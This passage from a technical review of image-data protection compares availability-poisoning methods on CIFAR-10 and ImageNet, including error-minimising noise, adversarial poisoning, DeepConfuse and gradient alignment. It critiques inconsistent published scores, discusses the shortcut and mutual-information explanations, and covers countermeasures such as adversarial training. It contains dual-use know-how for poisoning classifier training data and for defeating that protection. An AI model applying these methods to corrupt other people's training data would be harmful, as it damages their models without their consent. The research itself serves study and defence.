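The class-wise noise can come from a different dataset than the one it protects. Huang and colleagues generated it on ImageNet, matched the classes by appearance (zebras for horses, for example), and added it to CIFAR-10. Three different networks trained on the result reached around 10% accuracy. Noise covering only a 16-by-16 patch at a random position still lowered accuracy to 19.19%, but an 8-by-8 patch left it at 87.23%.

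### Adversarial poisoning

Adversarial poisoning raises the loss. Fowl and colleagues train a surrogate on clean images for 40 epochs, fix its weights, and run 250 steps of projected gradient descent on each image. This replaces the two-level problem with an ordinary search for adversarial examples, which doesn't require modeling the trainer's training run.

They also tried a class-targeted version, in which the protector picks a wrong class for each true class and moves every image towards it. On CIFAR-10 they shifted each class number by three, so cat pictures moved towards "frog" and frog pictures towards "truck".

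The proposed explanation is that the added features act like wrong labels, so a network trained on cat pictures with added frog features should mistake clean frogs for cats. The classes the trained network confused did match those the protector had paired.

To test the explanation further, they relabelled each perturbed image with the class the surrogate now assigned to it. This change alone raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 6.25% to between 76% and 79%, depending on the form of the labels. They then had the same surrogate label photographs of house numbers, and a network trained on those reached only about 30% on CIFAR-10. Most of the useful information must therefore have been in the perturbed images, not just in the surrogate's labels.

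### Why it beat gradient alignment

On ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues report 1.57% accuracy for adversarial poisoning and 37.58% for gradient alignment, both after 40 epochs of training. The 1.57% comes from the class-targeted version of adversarial poisoning. The plain version, which simply maximises the loss, left accuracy at 36.63% after 100 epochs, hardly different from gradient alignment. The class-targeted version left accuracy at 1.45% in the same 100-epoch test, so nearly all of the advantage on ImageNet comes from choosing the wrong classes in advance, not from the number of epochs.

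Fowl and colleagues suspect that plain loss maximisation pushes images towards a small number of classes. Suppose images from 1,000 classes all moved towards the same 50. About 20 labels would share each added feature, so a network relying on these features alone would be right only about one time in 20, and it would have to learn from the photographs to do better. If the protector instead pairs each class with a different wrong class, the added feature identifies the label exactly.

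On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, even the plain version did far better than gradient alignment. Choosing the classes still helped at a tighter bound of 4/255, where it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 40.14% to 23.79%. At 8/255, accuracy was already below chance with both versions.

No experiment in the paper isolates the reason gradient alignment is weaker on CIFAR-10. It is probably weaker because features transfer between networks better than gradient directions do. Gradient alignment controls weight updates only at the surrogate's own weights, whereas adversarial poisoning adds features that many networks respond to. Perturbations computed on a small convolutional network held ResNet-18 to 10.05% accuracy, and those from VGG-19 held it to 18.53%.

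The surrogate still has to rely on the fragile features that ordinary networks use. When Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained one, the trainer's ResNet-18 reached 81.79% accuracy. Such a surrogate doesn't use many of these features, so its perturbations contain few of them.

Adversarial poisoning also takes less computation. A typical CIFAR-10 run, including training the surrogate, took about six hours on four GPUs, compared with almost 19 hours for gradient alignment.

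### Two rows from an older experiment

The scores for random noise and TensorClog are identical, to two decimal places, to those in the March paper on gradient alignment. In that paper the network trained on clean images reached 93.16%, not 94.56%. Comparing the old scores with the new baseline makes both methods look more harmful than they were:

| Method | Accuracy lost, June baseline | Accuracy lost, March baseline |
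|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4.04 points | 2.64 points |
| TensorClog | 10.32 points | 8.92 points |

The June baseline overstates the effect of noise by about half. The baseline doesn't affect the gap between TensorClog and noise, since both scores come from the same experiment.

Even the March baseline is slightly uncertain. Fowl and colleagues report 93.16%, with a standard error of 0.08 points, for both their grey-box and black-box tests, although the training recipes differed. They probably measured the baseline once and reused it, in which case one set of results is compared with a baseline from the wrong recipe.

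The other rows are harder to trace. The figure for error-minimising noise is close but not equal to the 19.93% that Huang and colleagues published, which suggests that it came from a new run. The June paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained 31.10% for DeepConfuse. Feng and colleagues had reported 28.77%, but for a much smaller classifier.

The same paper also has a comparison on faces, which gives 86% accuracy without protection, 16% with error-minimising noise and 8% with class-targeted adversarial poisoning. The first two figures match those of Huang and colleagues, who protected 50 people in a collection of more than 10,000. But their 86% was the accuracy on the people they left unprotected, not on the same 50 before protection.

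The protectors in the two experiments also had different resources. Huang and colleagues made their noise using photographs of 100 celebrities from a separate collection, while Fowl and colleagues used a surrogate model already trained on the collection they were protecting. This may account for some of the difference between 16% and 8%.

### Five scores for gradient alignment

The March paper contains four different accuracies for gradient alignment on CIFAR-10, all with ResNet-18, the full dataset and a bound of 8/255. The appendix identifies which runs used the protector's training recipe (grey-box) and which used the public one (black-box).

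| Experiment | Setting | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with noise and TensorClog | Grey-box | 36.83% |
| Baseline for visibility penalties and countermeasures | Grey-box | 44.82% |
| Baseline for protectors with fewer images | Black-box | 46.66% |
| Transfer to other networks | Black-box | 55.34% |

The protection is weaker in the black-box setting, as expected. But the two grey-box scores differ by 8 points and the two black-box scores by almost 9, so the recipe can't be the whole explanation. The small standard errors (1.94 points for the 36.83% result and 0.80 for the 55.34% result) probably reflect repeated training on one set of perturbed images. The scores could easily vary more than that if the researchers computed new perturbations for each experiment.

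None of the four equals the 53.67% in the June table. Fowl and colleagues took their June training setup from the same public code as the March black-box tests, but trained for 100 epochs instead of 50, so the 53.67% most likely comes from a new black-box run. That makes the figure a reasonable comparison for adversarial poisoning, which they also tested in a black-box setting.

However, the noise and TensorClog scores come from the grey-box recipe, under which gradient alignment had reached 36.83%, so the June table mixes the two settings. The gaps are large enough that gradient alignment clearly beats TensorClog either way.

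### Self-Ensemble Protection and its borrowed baselines

In their paper on Self-Ensemble Protection, Chen and colleagues list the same scores for clean training, random noise, TensorClog, gradient alignment and DeepConfuse. They say they reused the results from the June paper, so the matching scores don't independently confirm those results.

Their appendix lists settings for every baseline, which could be misleading because some of these settings can't have produced the borrowed scores. For TensorClog, it lists at most 100 iterations, fewer than the 240 steps per attempt in Fowl and colleagues' procedure. For random noise, it lists a variance of 8/255, which taken literally means a standard deviation of about 45/255, far beyond the stated bound.

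Six of Chen and colleagues' scores for error-minimising noise, covering two networks and three datasets, also exactly match those of Huang and colleagues. This matters most on ImageNet, where their settings differed. Huang and colleagues used a bound of 16/255 and protected all 100 classes in their subset, while Chen and colleagues used 8/255 and protected only ten of the 100. When only some classes are protected, as in the TensorClog test on automobiles alone, the mere presence of a perturbation can mark a protected class, which makes low accuracy easier to achieve.

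Their own method, which combines saved versions of one surrogate, still looks strong on CIFAR-10. At 8/255 it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 4.73%. That is not much of an improvement on 6.25%, since both are below chance. Their tests at 2/255 are more informative, and there they ran adversarial poisoning themselves with a similar amount of computation:

| Method at 2/255 | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
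| Adversarial poisoning | 41.35% |
| Saved versions from one training run | 19.92% |
| 30 separately trained networks | 16.32% |
| Saved versions, with images moved towards the average features of a wrong class | 16.91% |
| The same, with steadier gradient estimates | 14.68% |

Most of the gain comes from using several stages of training. The 30 separate networks did only slightly better than the saved versions, but took 30 times as much training.

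### The disagreement over adversarial examples

Huang and colleagues had also tested perturbations that raise the loss. They found that sample-wise ones hardly interfered with training, and concluded that networks are robust to them. Fowl and colleagues later used the same kind of sample-wise perturbation, with the same bound and dataset, and it was the strongest method in their table.

One clear difference is the number of optimisation steps. Huang and colleagues used 20, compared with 250 in the later paper. Fowl and colleagues varied the number in their own experiments and measured these accuracies for ResNet-18:

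| Steps | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76.35% |
| 50 | 16.53% |
| 100 | 9.87% |
| 250 | 6.25% |

The first row is a separate attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step. No test used 20 steps, but the result would probably fall between 16.53% and 76.35%. More steps therefore explain part of the disagreement.

The exact loss matters too. When the loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack was used instead, ResNet-18 reached 48.40%, while GoogLeNet fell to 19.25%. Augmenting the images during optimisation made little difference. The figure was 6.17% with augmentation and 6.96% without it.

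Chance may explain much of the rest. In their appendix, Fowl and colleagues describe plain loss maximisation as unstable, with some sets of perturbations working far better than others. They suspect the random starting pattern affects which wrong classes the images move towards. They also say the scores they report for this version come from one of their "better performing poisoned datasets".

A protector can reasonably make several versions, test each, and release the best. But this means 6.25% is the best of several results, and a single attempt could easily do worse. The class-targeted version scored 7.25% and is more stable, so 7.25% would have been a safer figure for the table.

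### What happens when other researchers run the methods

Independent runs of the three strongest methods produced very different results. In the table, the trainer uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch in the first two rows and a pretrained ResNet-50 in the third.

| Test | DeepConfuse | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues, 2021 | 31.10% | 19.85% | 6.25% |
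| *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, 2025 | 18.51% | 26.52% | 29.85% |
| Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026 | 40.21% | 30.76% | 76.56% |

The 2025 test exactly reverses the order of 2021, although these first two rows use the same network, dataset and bound. In 2026, error-minimising noise came first and adversarial poisoning was by far the weakest. This last row is a different and probably harder test, because a pretrained network already has useful features before training on the protected images.

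Hapuarachchi and Xiong found similar contradictions in earlier papers and concluded that the results depend heavily on the dataset and architecture. In one study, adversarial poisoning protected better than Yuan and Wu's method, and in another it protected worse.

Yuan and Wu had introduced their method, the neural tangent generalization attack, in 2021 with DeepConfuse as a baseline. Its formula for how very wide networks train depends on a kernel $K$, which measures how similar two images' gradients are, averaged over random starting weights. For a squared loss, the average prediction for clean images $X'$ after training for time $t$ on perturbed images $X$ with labels $Y$ is

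$$\bar f_t(X')=K_{X'X}\,K_{XX}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta tK_{XX}}\big)Y$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $I$ the identity matrix. The protector can differentiate this formula with respect to the pixels of $X$, which avoids backpropagating through a training run. It solves the trainer's half of the two-level problem, but for an idealised network instead of the one the trainer will use.

Yuan and Wu reported that their method lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from about 92% to 33% and beat DeepConfuse in black-box tests. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's experiments, the method left accuracy at 55.32%, 15 points higher than DeepConfuse did. They also cite another group's ResNet-18 result of 40.78%. Yuan and Wu had trouble getting DeepConfuse to converge, which may partly explain why their method beat it in the original tests.

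The 2025 figure for DeepConfuse on ResNet-18 is 18.51%, below the previous range of 22.74% to 41.10%. The method clearly works on CIFAR-10, but a single figure is a poor guide to how well. On CIFAR-100, it gave only weak protection in the 2025 test, with 54.66% accuracy compared with 75.23% after clean training.

TensorClog's low ranking looks secure, since it gave even less protection when Liu and colleagues reran it. Gradient alignment clearly does more damage than TensorClog and noise. It probably does less than DeepConfuse, but its scores run from 36.83% to 55.34% and overlap with DeepConfuse's weakest result. All five gradient alignment scores also come from the group that invented the method.

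The 2021 ranking of the top three methods does not hold up. Someone choosing among them to protect images would learn more from testing each on the relevant kind of images than from the ranking.

### Which methods researchers still compare

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) responded to this problem with *APBench*, a shared benchmark for protections and countermeasures. They argue that new methods can't be compared accurately when experimental setups differ. The 2025 test followed their setup, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong recommend the benchmark for future work. Using common code removes some accidental differences, but not the variation between one set of perturbations and the next.

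The 2025 and 2026 comparisons both include DeepConfuse, but neither includes random noise, TensorClog or gradient alignment. Most of the other methods in the two studies are newer, and several use simple patterns that need no surrogate.

In the 2025 test, synthetic patterns that a linear classifier can separate by class gave the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy, 10.23%. One-pixel shortcut, which changes a single pixel in the same way in every image of a class, came next at 11.98%. It doesn't obey the 8/255 bound because it limits the number of changed pixels, not the size of the change. In the 2026 test on a pretrained network, error-minimising noise gave the lowest accuracy, 30.76%, followed by one-pixel shortcut at 32.21%.

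Scores in the standard test are already so close to chance that lowering them further is weak evidence of progress. Testing with a smaller bound or a pretrained network makes it easier to tell methods apart.

### Measures beyond test accuracy

To test whether protected images help a trainer who also has clean ones, researchers can compare a network trained on the mixture with one trained on the clean images alone. Test accuracy after training on a fully protected dataset doesn't show this. When Huang and colleagues left 20% of CIFAR-10 clean, a network trained on only those clean images reached 84.30% accuracy. Adding the other 80% with sample-wise error-minimising noise raised accuracy to 86.85%, a gain of 2.55 points. In a similar test of adversarial poisoning, Fowl and colleagues found a gain of only 0.33 points, from 87.90% to 88.23%. For a private individual, the gain from adding protected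 images is more relevant than the scores in the main table.

A trainer may also want a network for tasks other than classification. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* reports tests on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor images labelled for several tasks, including depth estimation and dividing an image into regions. The error-minimising noise had little effect on a network that learned these tasks together. A pattern that identifies the class "kitchen" gives no direct information about how far away each wall is.

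Contrastive learning is a further test because it needs no class labels. It trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports that most existing methods can't protect images against both contrastive learning and ordinary supervised training.

The 2025 paper also proposes a measure called unlearnable distance, which looks at the training process instead of the final accuracy. For the weights $\theta_l$ of each layer, it asks how much a small change $v$ could alter the training loss:

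$$\max_{\|v\|\le\epsilon}\big|\mathcal{L}(\theta_l+v)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_l)\big|$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the change to the weights, not to the pixels. If the result is above a threshold taken from clean training, those weights count as learnable. The distance is the average number of learnable sets of weights during protected training, divided by the number during clean training. A value near zero is supposed to mean the network can learn little from the data.

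On CIFAR-10, error-minimising noise scores 0.187 and DeepConfuse 0.301, but adversarial poisoning scores 1.639. The paper concludes that adversarial poisoning doesn't make data truly unlearnable, since the network still learns, just the wrong features. This distinction between mechanisms is useful, but it matters less to a protector, who mainly wants the network to be useless. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, DeepConfuse scores 1.828, apparently worse than no protection, although the trained network is only 5% accurate.

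Some of the published distances are also wrong. For adversarial poisoning on a vision transformer, the paper gives 0.584, which is the transformer's count of 1.94 divided by 3.32, the clean count for ResNet-18. Dividing by the transformer's own clean count of 1.15 gives 1.69. The paper cites the lower figure as evidence that the distance for adversarial poisoning falls on stronger networks, while the distance for other methods rises. With the correct baselines, the distance for adversarial poisoning is 1.64 for ResNet-18, 6.04 for ResNet-50 and 1.69 for the transformer, so the claimed fall disappears.

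## Why a faint pattern can displace the image content

DeepConfuse raises the loss on clean images, error-minimising noise lowers the loss on protected ones, and adversarial poisoning raises it on protected ones. All three leave ResNet-18 with low accuracy on clean images. Yu and colleagues suspected that the patterns share a property that makes them work.

### Sorting the perturbations with a linear model

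To look for it, they generated CIFAR-10 perturbations with each method's published code. They flattened each perturbation into a vector, scaled it to length 1, and gave it the label of the image it was made for. They then fitted a linear classifier and a two-layer network with 30 hidden units to the perturbations alone. The table gives the share of these examples that each model fitted correctly.

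| Data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse | 100% | 100% |
| Yuan and Wu's method | 100% | 100% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial poisoning, plain | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial poisoning, class-targeted | 100% | 100% |

Data are linearly separable if a linear classifier can sort them without error. A perfect score on this test means the perturbations within a class must have a lot in common, even though the test has no held-out examples. A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs can usually split randomly labelled points into two groups only if there are no more than about 6,000 of them. Here there are 50,000, too many for memorisation to explain the score.

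This test included only one of the four early methods, DeepConfuse. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested class-wise random noise and also found 100%, as expected with only ten different patterns. Neither group tested TensorClog or gradient alignment.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the perturbations act as shortcuts, which the network learns because they are easier to learn than the features of the photographs. Learning them slows the learning of other features, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct class rises. Once the pattern alone has raised that probability from 0.1 to 0.99, the training signal for the photograph's features is about a ninetieth of its initial strength.

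This works only if the network learns the pattern early. Class-wise random noise is a partial exception, since the network learns from the photographs for several epochs before it starts relying on the noise.

### Building a shortcut directly

Effective perturbations could be separable without that being the reason they work. Yu and colleagues therefore made noise with no other purpose than to be separable:

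1. Assign each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, and draw a random point near that corner for every image in the class.
2. Turn each coordinate of the point into an 8-by-8 block of identical pixels, and crop the assembled blocks to the size of the image.
3. Scale the pattern to a fixed length and add it to the image.

This took less than three seconds for CIFAR-10 and needed no surrogate model. ResNet-18 then reached 13.54% accuracy on clean test images, lower than in any published test of DeepConfuse or gradient alignment on that network. VGG-11 reached 28.3%. The bound differs slightly from the usual one. It limits the pattern's length to about 1.3, compared with 1.74 for full-strength noise of ±8/255, but lets single pixels change by more than 8/255.

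The paper calls linear separability a sufficient condition for protection, but one of its experiments counts against this. Noise with a separately drawn value for every pixel, instead of blocks, was presumably just as separable, yet test accuracy stayed high when training used ordinary cropping and mirroring, so the pattern also has to survive the trainer's augmentation.

For comparison, the paper lists a test accuracy of 48.07% for TensorClog, far below the 84.24% that Fowl and colleagues measured. Its figures for DeepConfuse, error-minimising noise and adversarial poisoning match the original publications, so the TensorClog figure may also come from the original experiment, where the protector knew the feature extractor. If so, accuracy without TensorClog would have been about 86%, based on the reported 272% increase in test error.

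### Features of the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues' more specific explanation of adversarial poisoning is that it adds real features of a wrong class to correctly labelled images. If so, a network trained on these images would link those features with the wrong label and confidently misclassify clean photographs that contain them, so accuracy can fall below chance. A network that relies on synthetic blocks would instead perform at about chance, because clean photographs don't contain the blocks.

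ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of the adversarially poisoned training images but correctly classified only 6.16% of their clean originals. Wrong-class features or an arbitrary shortcut could explain this gap equally well. Ordinary overfitting can't explain it, because an overfitted network still recognises the pictures it trained on.

Fowl and colleagues' relabelling experiment distinguishes the two explanations better. Relabelling raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 6.25% to at least 75.69%. If the patterns were arbitrary, relabelling shouldn't have helped, because clean photographs would still lack them.

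In a further test, the researchers removed every cat picture from the relabelled training set. The images labelled "cat" were aeroplanes with added cat features, but the trained network still recognised clean cats. It failed on clean frogs, because the frog features had been added to the missing cat pictures. The frog pictures in the training set had added truck features and the label "truck". The network tended to call clean frogs trucks, so it had evidently learned from the pictures as well as from the perturbations.

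Wrong-class features are a kind of shortcut, because they predict the labels during training and mislead the network afterwards. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and the wrong-class account explains why some shortcuts push accuracy below chance.

### Predictions for DeepConfuse and gradient alignment

The shortcut account predicts that a model can recover the label from the perturbation alone. DeepConfuse's results fit this prediction in both the linear test and Feng and colleagues' own noise-only test.

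If the wrong-class account is right, networks should also make consistent mistakes on clean images, and relabelling should raise accuracy substantially. DeepConfuse's 0.25% accuracy on MNIST fits the first prediction. But every published accuracy for DeepConfuse on CIFAR-10 is well above chance, so wrong-class features are at most part of the explanation there. Any network trained on clean images could supply the new labels for a relabelling test, but Fowl and colleagues ran theirs only on adversarial poisoning.

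The gradient alignment objective favours wrong-class features fairly directly. To make training push a network towards calling clean dogs "cat", the protector can add dog features to pictures labelled "cat". If the optimisation does this, the trained network's mistakes should follow the surrogate's confusions, and relabelling should help. The shortcut account predicts that these perturbations are also separable, though perhaps less cleanly than DeepConfuse's, because the protection is weaker. It predicts little separability for TensorClog, at least in the tests where the network learned mostly from the photographs.

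Without separability or relabelling tests, it is unclear whether gradient alignment's patterns are poor shortcuts or good ones that the network learns too late. Fitting a linear model to existing perturbations would be a first step that takes little compute.

### A pattern that a linear model cannot sort

*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* provides a counterexample to the idea that protection requires linear separability. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues generate each pattern from a formula in which every new value is a weighted sum of eight earlier ones:

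$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}$$

The protector chooses a set of weights $\beta$ for each class and colour channel. For every image, the protector fills the first two rows and columns of a pattern with fresh random numbers, then slides a 3-by-3 window across it, using the weights to compute the missing corner value from the other eight. The protector then discards the random edges, scales the pattern to length 1.0 and adds it to the image.

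Two patterns for the same class can look completely different, but they obey the same rule. A 3-by-3 filter containing the weights $\beta$ and a final −1 computes

$$\beta_1x_{t-1}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}-x_t=0$$

at every position. Convolutional networks consist largely of such sliding filters. The researchers wrote down the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, without training it, and it classified the patterns perfectly.

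A linear classifier fits only 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images in the same test. This is probably because the starting numbers are negative as often as positive, so a pattern and its exact negative are equally likely. The patterns in a class therefore average to about zero, which leaves a linear classifier no fixed template to match.

The protection is still strong. ResNet-18 reached 11.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 14.28% when the patterns were half as long. Class-wise random noise of that length gave no protection. The same ten sets of weights also protected two other ten-class datasets. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) conclude that perturbations don't need to be linearly separable to work, and suggest that "simple" may describe effective ones better.

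What counts as simple depends on the network. Zhu and colleagues trained several kinds on protected CIFAR-10 images and measured accuracy on clean ones:

| Trainer's network | Clean training | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisoning | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, fully connected | 56.15% | 32.50% | 55.78% | 56.75% |
| Three layers, fully connected | 62.12% | 28.54% | 61.03% | 62.02% |
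| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 80.68% | 26.30% | 31.38% | 73.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 11.21% | 17.41% |

Fully connected networks have no sliding filters, and the autoregressive patterns hardly affect them. Adversarial poisoning also has little effect on them, which is more surprising because its perturbations are linearly separable.

The reason may be that the trainer sees the perturbations only on top of photographs, where a pattern that is easy to classify alone can be hard to pick out. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the perturbed images. These fitted all the images with error-minimising noise but only 62.40% of those with adversarial poisoning, not much more than the 53.94% for clean images.

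This doesn't explain every case. A linear classifier fitted only 31.48% of the images altered by Yuan and Wu's method, a smaller share than it fitted of clean images, yet the method still lowered the two-layer network's accuracy to 39.34%.

### Useful features in networks that score badly

A network with low test accuracy may still have learned a lot about photographs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues checked other protections in the same way as class-wise random noise, by retraining only the network's last layer on 5,000 clean images. The best result from each training run was:

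| Protection during training | Accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| No training, random weights | 35.97% |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 34.09% |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 39.56% |
| Autoregressive perturbations | 58.73% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 69.99% |

Error-minimising noise comes closest to keeping the network from learning anything useful. With adversarial poisoning, the features kept improving during training while test accuracy fell below chance. This supports the wrong-class account, because a network that has learned real features but assigns them to the wrong classes needs only a new final layer to correct the assignment. With autoregressive patterns, as with class-wise random noise, useful features appeared early and later deteriorated.

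The result is more of a concern for privacy than for protection, because the network has learned from pictures whose owners didn't want it to. A trainer who has 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images can train a ResNet-18 on them alone, which gave 82.30% accuracy in the tests by Fowl and colleagues. Using the same images to retrain the last layer of a network trained on protected images works less well. This test did not include DeepConfuse, TensorClog or gradient alignment.

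### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues propose a more general explanation. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(Z,Z')=H(Z')-H(Z'\mid Z)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $Z$ is the features of clean images, and $Z'$ is the features of their protected versions. If knowing $Z$ removes much of the uncertainty about $Z'$, their mutual information is high. The researchers argue that effective protection always lowers it.

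Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of features, so the paper projects the features onto random directions, estimates it for pairs of single numbers, and averages the results. The average was 0.712 for clean images, 0.675 for random noise, 0.640 for error-minimising noise and 0.587 for adversarial poisoning. Across ten kinds of perturbation, the rank correlation between lost mutual information and lost accuracy was 0.78. The ten include random noise but not TensorClog, DeepConfuse or gradient alignment.

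Much of that correlation comes from the two extremes, random noise and the researchers' own method, which they designed to lower mutual information. Recomputing it from the published figures for the other eight methods gives 0.57, which could easily be due to chance with so few. For example, the autoregressive patterns have the lowest mutual information of the eight but only the fifth-lowest accuracy.

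Changing the mutual information directly gives better evidence. Adding a mutual-information penalty to error-minimising noise lowered the estimate from 0.640 to 0.534 and ResNet-18's accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. The same change lowered accuracy under adversarial poisoning from 11.21% to 10.01%.

They also object that linear shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because linear classifiers trained on protected images still classify more than 30% of clean test images correctly, while the accuracy of deep networks can fall to 10%. They argue that a small pixel change can alter a linear classifier's output only slightly, whereas the layers of a deep network amplify it. The results in the table of network types fit this explanation for adversarial poisoning, but less clearly for error-minimising noise, which already does most of its damage in shallow networks.

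Their own method, MI-UE, makes the features of images in the same class more alike and those of different classes less alike. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%, and to 10.49% with a bound of only 4/255. The theory behind it is weaker than these results. It treats $H(Z'\mid Z)$ as a constant and concludes that reducing the spread of features within a class reduces mutual information. But dividing every feature by ten reduces the spread and leaves mutual information exactly the same, because both entropies fall by the same amount. (The published bound also adds this term where the proof subtracts it.)

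Mutual information seems to refine the shortcut explanation more than replace it. It is estimated within each class, so for cats it measures how much a protected picture's features reveal about the clean original's features, beyond the fact that both show a cat. A strong shortcut would lower this number by making all protected cats look alike to the network, which is close to what MI-UE optimizes for.

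### Protection from a linear classifier alone

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, go back to linear models and use one as the surrogate. They train a linear classifier $f$ on clean images, fix it, and choose each perturbation $\delta$ to minimise

$$0.9\,\mathcal{L}(f(\delta),y)+0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x-\delta),\text{uniform}\big)$$

The first term makes the classifier recognise the image's class in $\delta$ alone. The second measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and makes the classifier unsure about $x-\delta$, the image the protector releases.

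Because the protector subtracts $\delta$, a released cat picture contains a pattern that makes the linear classifier less likely to predict "cat". A network trained on such pictures would learn to associate that pattern with cats, much as Feng and colleagues' support vector machine learned reversed templates of digits. The method thus combines a simple shortcut with something close to features of the wrong class.

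Making the CIFAR-10 perturbations took about 40 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 11 hours for adversarial poisoning in the same tests. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 12.77%, and the accuracy of four other networks fell to between 14% and 20%. On 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 66.00% to 2.26%. Strong protection in the standard test evidently doesn't require a deep surrogate.

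To check what the network had learned, Liu and colleagues added perturbations from the training set to randomly chosen clean test images. The network predicted the perturbation's class 96.36% of the time. The rate was 99.52% for autoregressive patterns, but only 17.97% for a version of error-minimising noise designed to resist adversarial training. Those perturbations are perfectly separable in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' test, so separability doesn't guarantee that a network will classify by the pattern when the underlying image changes.

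The paper argues more broadly that protective perturbations make deep networks behave more like linear ones and so limit what they can learn. It measures linearity indirectly, by how much accuracy a network loses when its test images are altered with a single large gradient step, an attack that works well on nearly linear functions. With half the training images protected, all eight methods tested made networks more vulnerable to this attack. At an attack strength of 1/255, the extra accuracy loss ranged from about 10 to 25 percentage points.

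This evidence is rather indirect, because a network that relies on fragile features would also be vulnerable, whether or not it was close to linear. The extra vulnerability also appeared when the protection had failed, since the network still reached 89.73% accuracy on unaltered test images with half the training images protected by the linear method. Linearity alone can't explain the lowest scores either, because Zhu and colleagues' linear classifiers still exceed 30% after training on protected images.

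Liu and colleagues also suggest why mixed training sets remain useful. They assume that the average gradients of clean and protected images are nearly at right angles, and report measurements that support this. A training step on the protected images then has little effect on performance on the clean ones, so a network trained on the mixture learns about as much as it would from the clean images alone. Gradient alignment is meant to go further and use the protected images to push the network towards wrong answers.

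## What a trainer can do to undo the protection

Nearly all the accuracies given so far are for trainers who used the released images unaltered. But a trainer can notice that something is wrong by testing the network on a few hundred clean labelled photographs, where it fails despite near-perfect training accuracy. A trainer who then suspects a protective pattern has several ways to respond.

Older defences against poisoned data are of little use here. Many are designed for datasets in which only a few images are altered, and they flag images whose features differ from the rest. Fowl and colleagues point out in the gradient alignment paper that perturbing the whole dataset leaves no clean majority for the altered images to stand out from.

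### The countermeasures tried on gradient alignment

They tested three other countermeasures on gradient alignment and later on class-targeted adversarial poisoning. The figures are ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| Countermeasure | Gradient alignment | Adversarial poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.82% | 7.25% |
| Differentially private training | 44.18% | 24.61% |
| Added random noise | 48.36% | 6.55% |
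| Gaussian smoothing | 24.26% | 11.94% |

Differentially private training limits the influence of any single image by shortening long gradients and adding random noise to the training gradient. It made almost no difference to the protection from gradient alignment, probably because that protection doesn't depend on any single image. If 50,000 images all push the weights in a similar direction, limiting each push leaves the overall direction much the same.

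The added noise was as strong as the perturbation but raised accuracy by less than four points. Random noise mostly cancels out, as it does with the matched filter, and barely hides the pattern.

Smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and it made gradient alignment's protection much stronger. Fowl and colleagues don't explain this result. Smoothing with a radius of 2 removes much of the detail in a 32-by-32 photograph, so part of the drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with the protective pattern. Training a network on clean images smoothed in the same way would have shown how much of the drop came from smoothing alone.

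### Adversarial training

Those tests leave out adversarial training, which researchers have long considered the most effective countermeasure. Tao, Feng and colleagues argued for it in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021). At every step of adversarial training, the trainer adds a further change $\eta$ to each image, chosen within a bound to raise the loss as much as possible.

There is a simple reason to expect this to work against any faint pattern. If the trainer's bound is at least as large as the protector's, then for every training image

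$$\mathcal{L}(F(x_i;\theta),y_i)\ \le\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i+\eta;\theta),y_i)$$

The right side is the loss that adversarial training lowers. The changes it covers include $\eta=-\delta_i$, which removes the perturbation and restores the clean image. If this loss is low, the network's loss on the clean images must also be low, even though the trainer never had access to them. The argument depends only on the perturbation's size.

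Adversarial training doesn't guarantee high accuracy, however. The inequality covers the originals of the training images but not new photographs, and a low worst-case loss is hard to achieve. The trainer also finds the worst change only approximately, typically with about ten steps of projected gradient descent.

The inequality also suggests that protections which exceed the bound, such as one-pixel shortcut, should survive adversarial training. In the APBench benchmark, Qin and colleagues found that models trained on images protected by one-pixel shortcut reached 14.95% accuracy with adversarial training and 14.69% without it.

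Fowl and colleagues measured 83.01% accuracy after adversarial training on images protected by class-targeted adversarial poisoning, compared with 94.56% after ordinary training on clean images. They also write that adversarial training is known to mitigate DeepConfuse, gradient alignment and error-minimising noise, but give no figures. Qin and colleagues report 76.85% accuracy for DeepConfuse after adversarial training. There is no published figure for gradient alignment, so the inequality is the best reason to believe that adversarial training works against it too.

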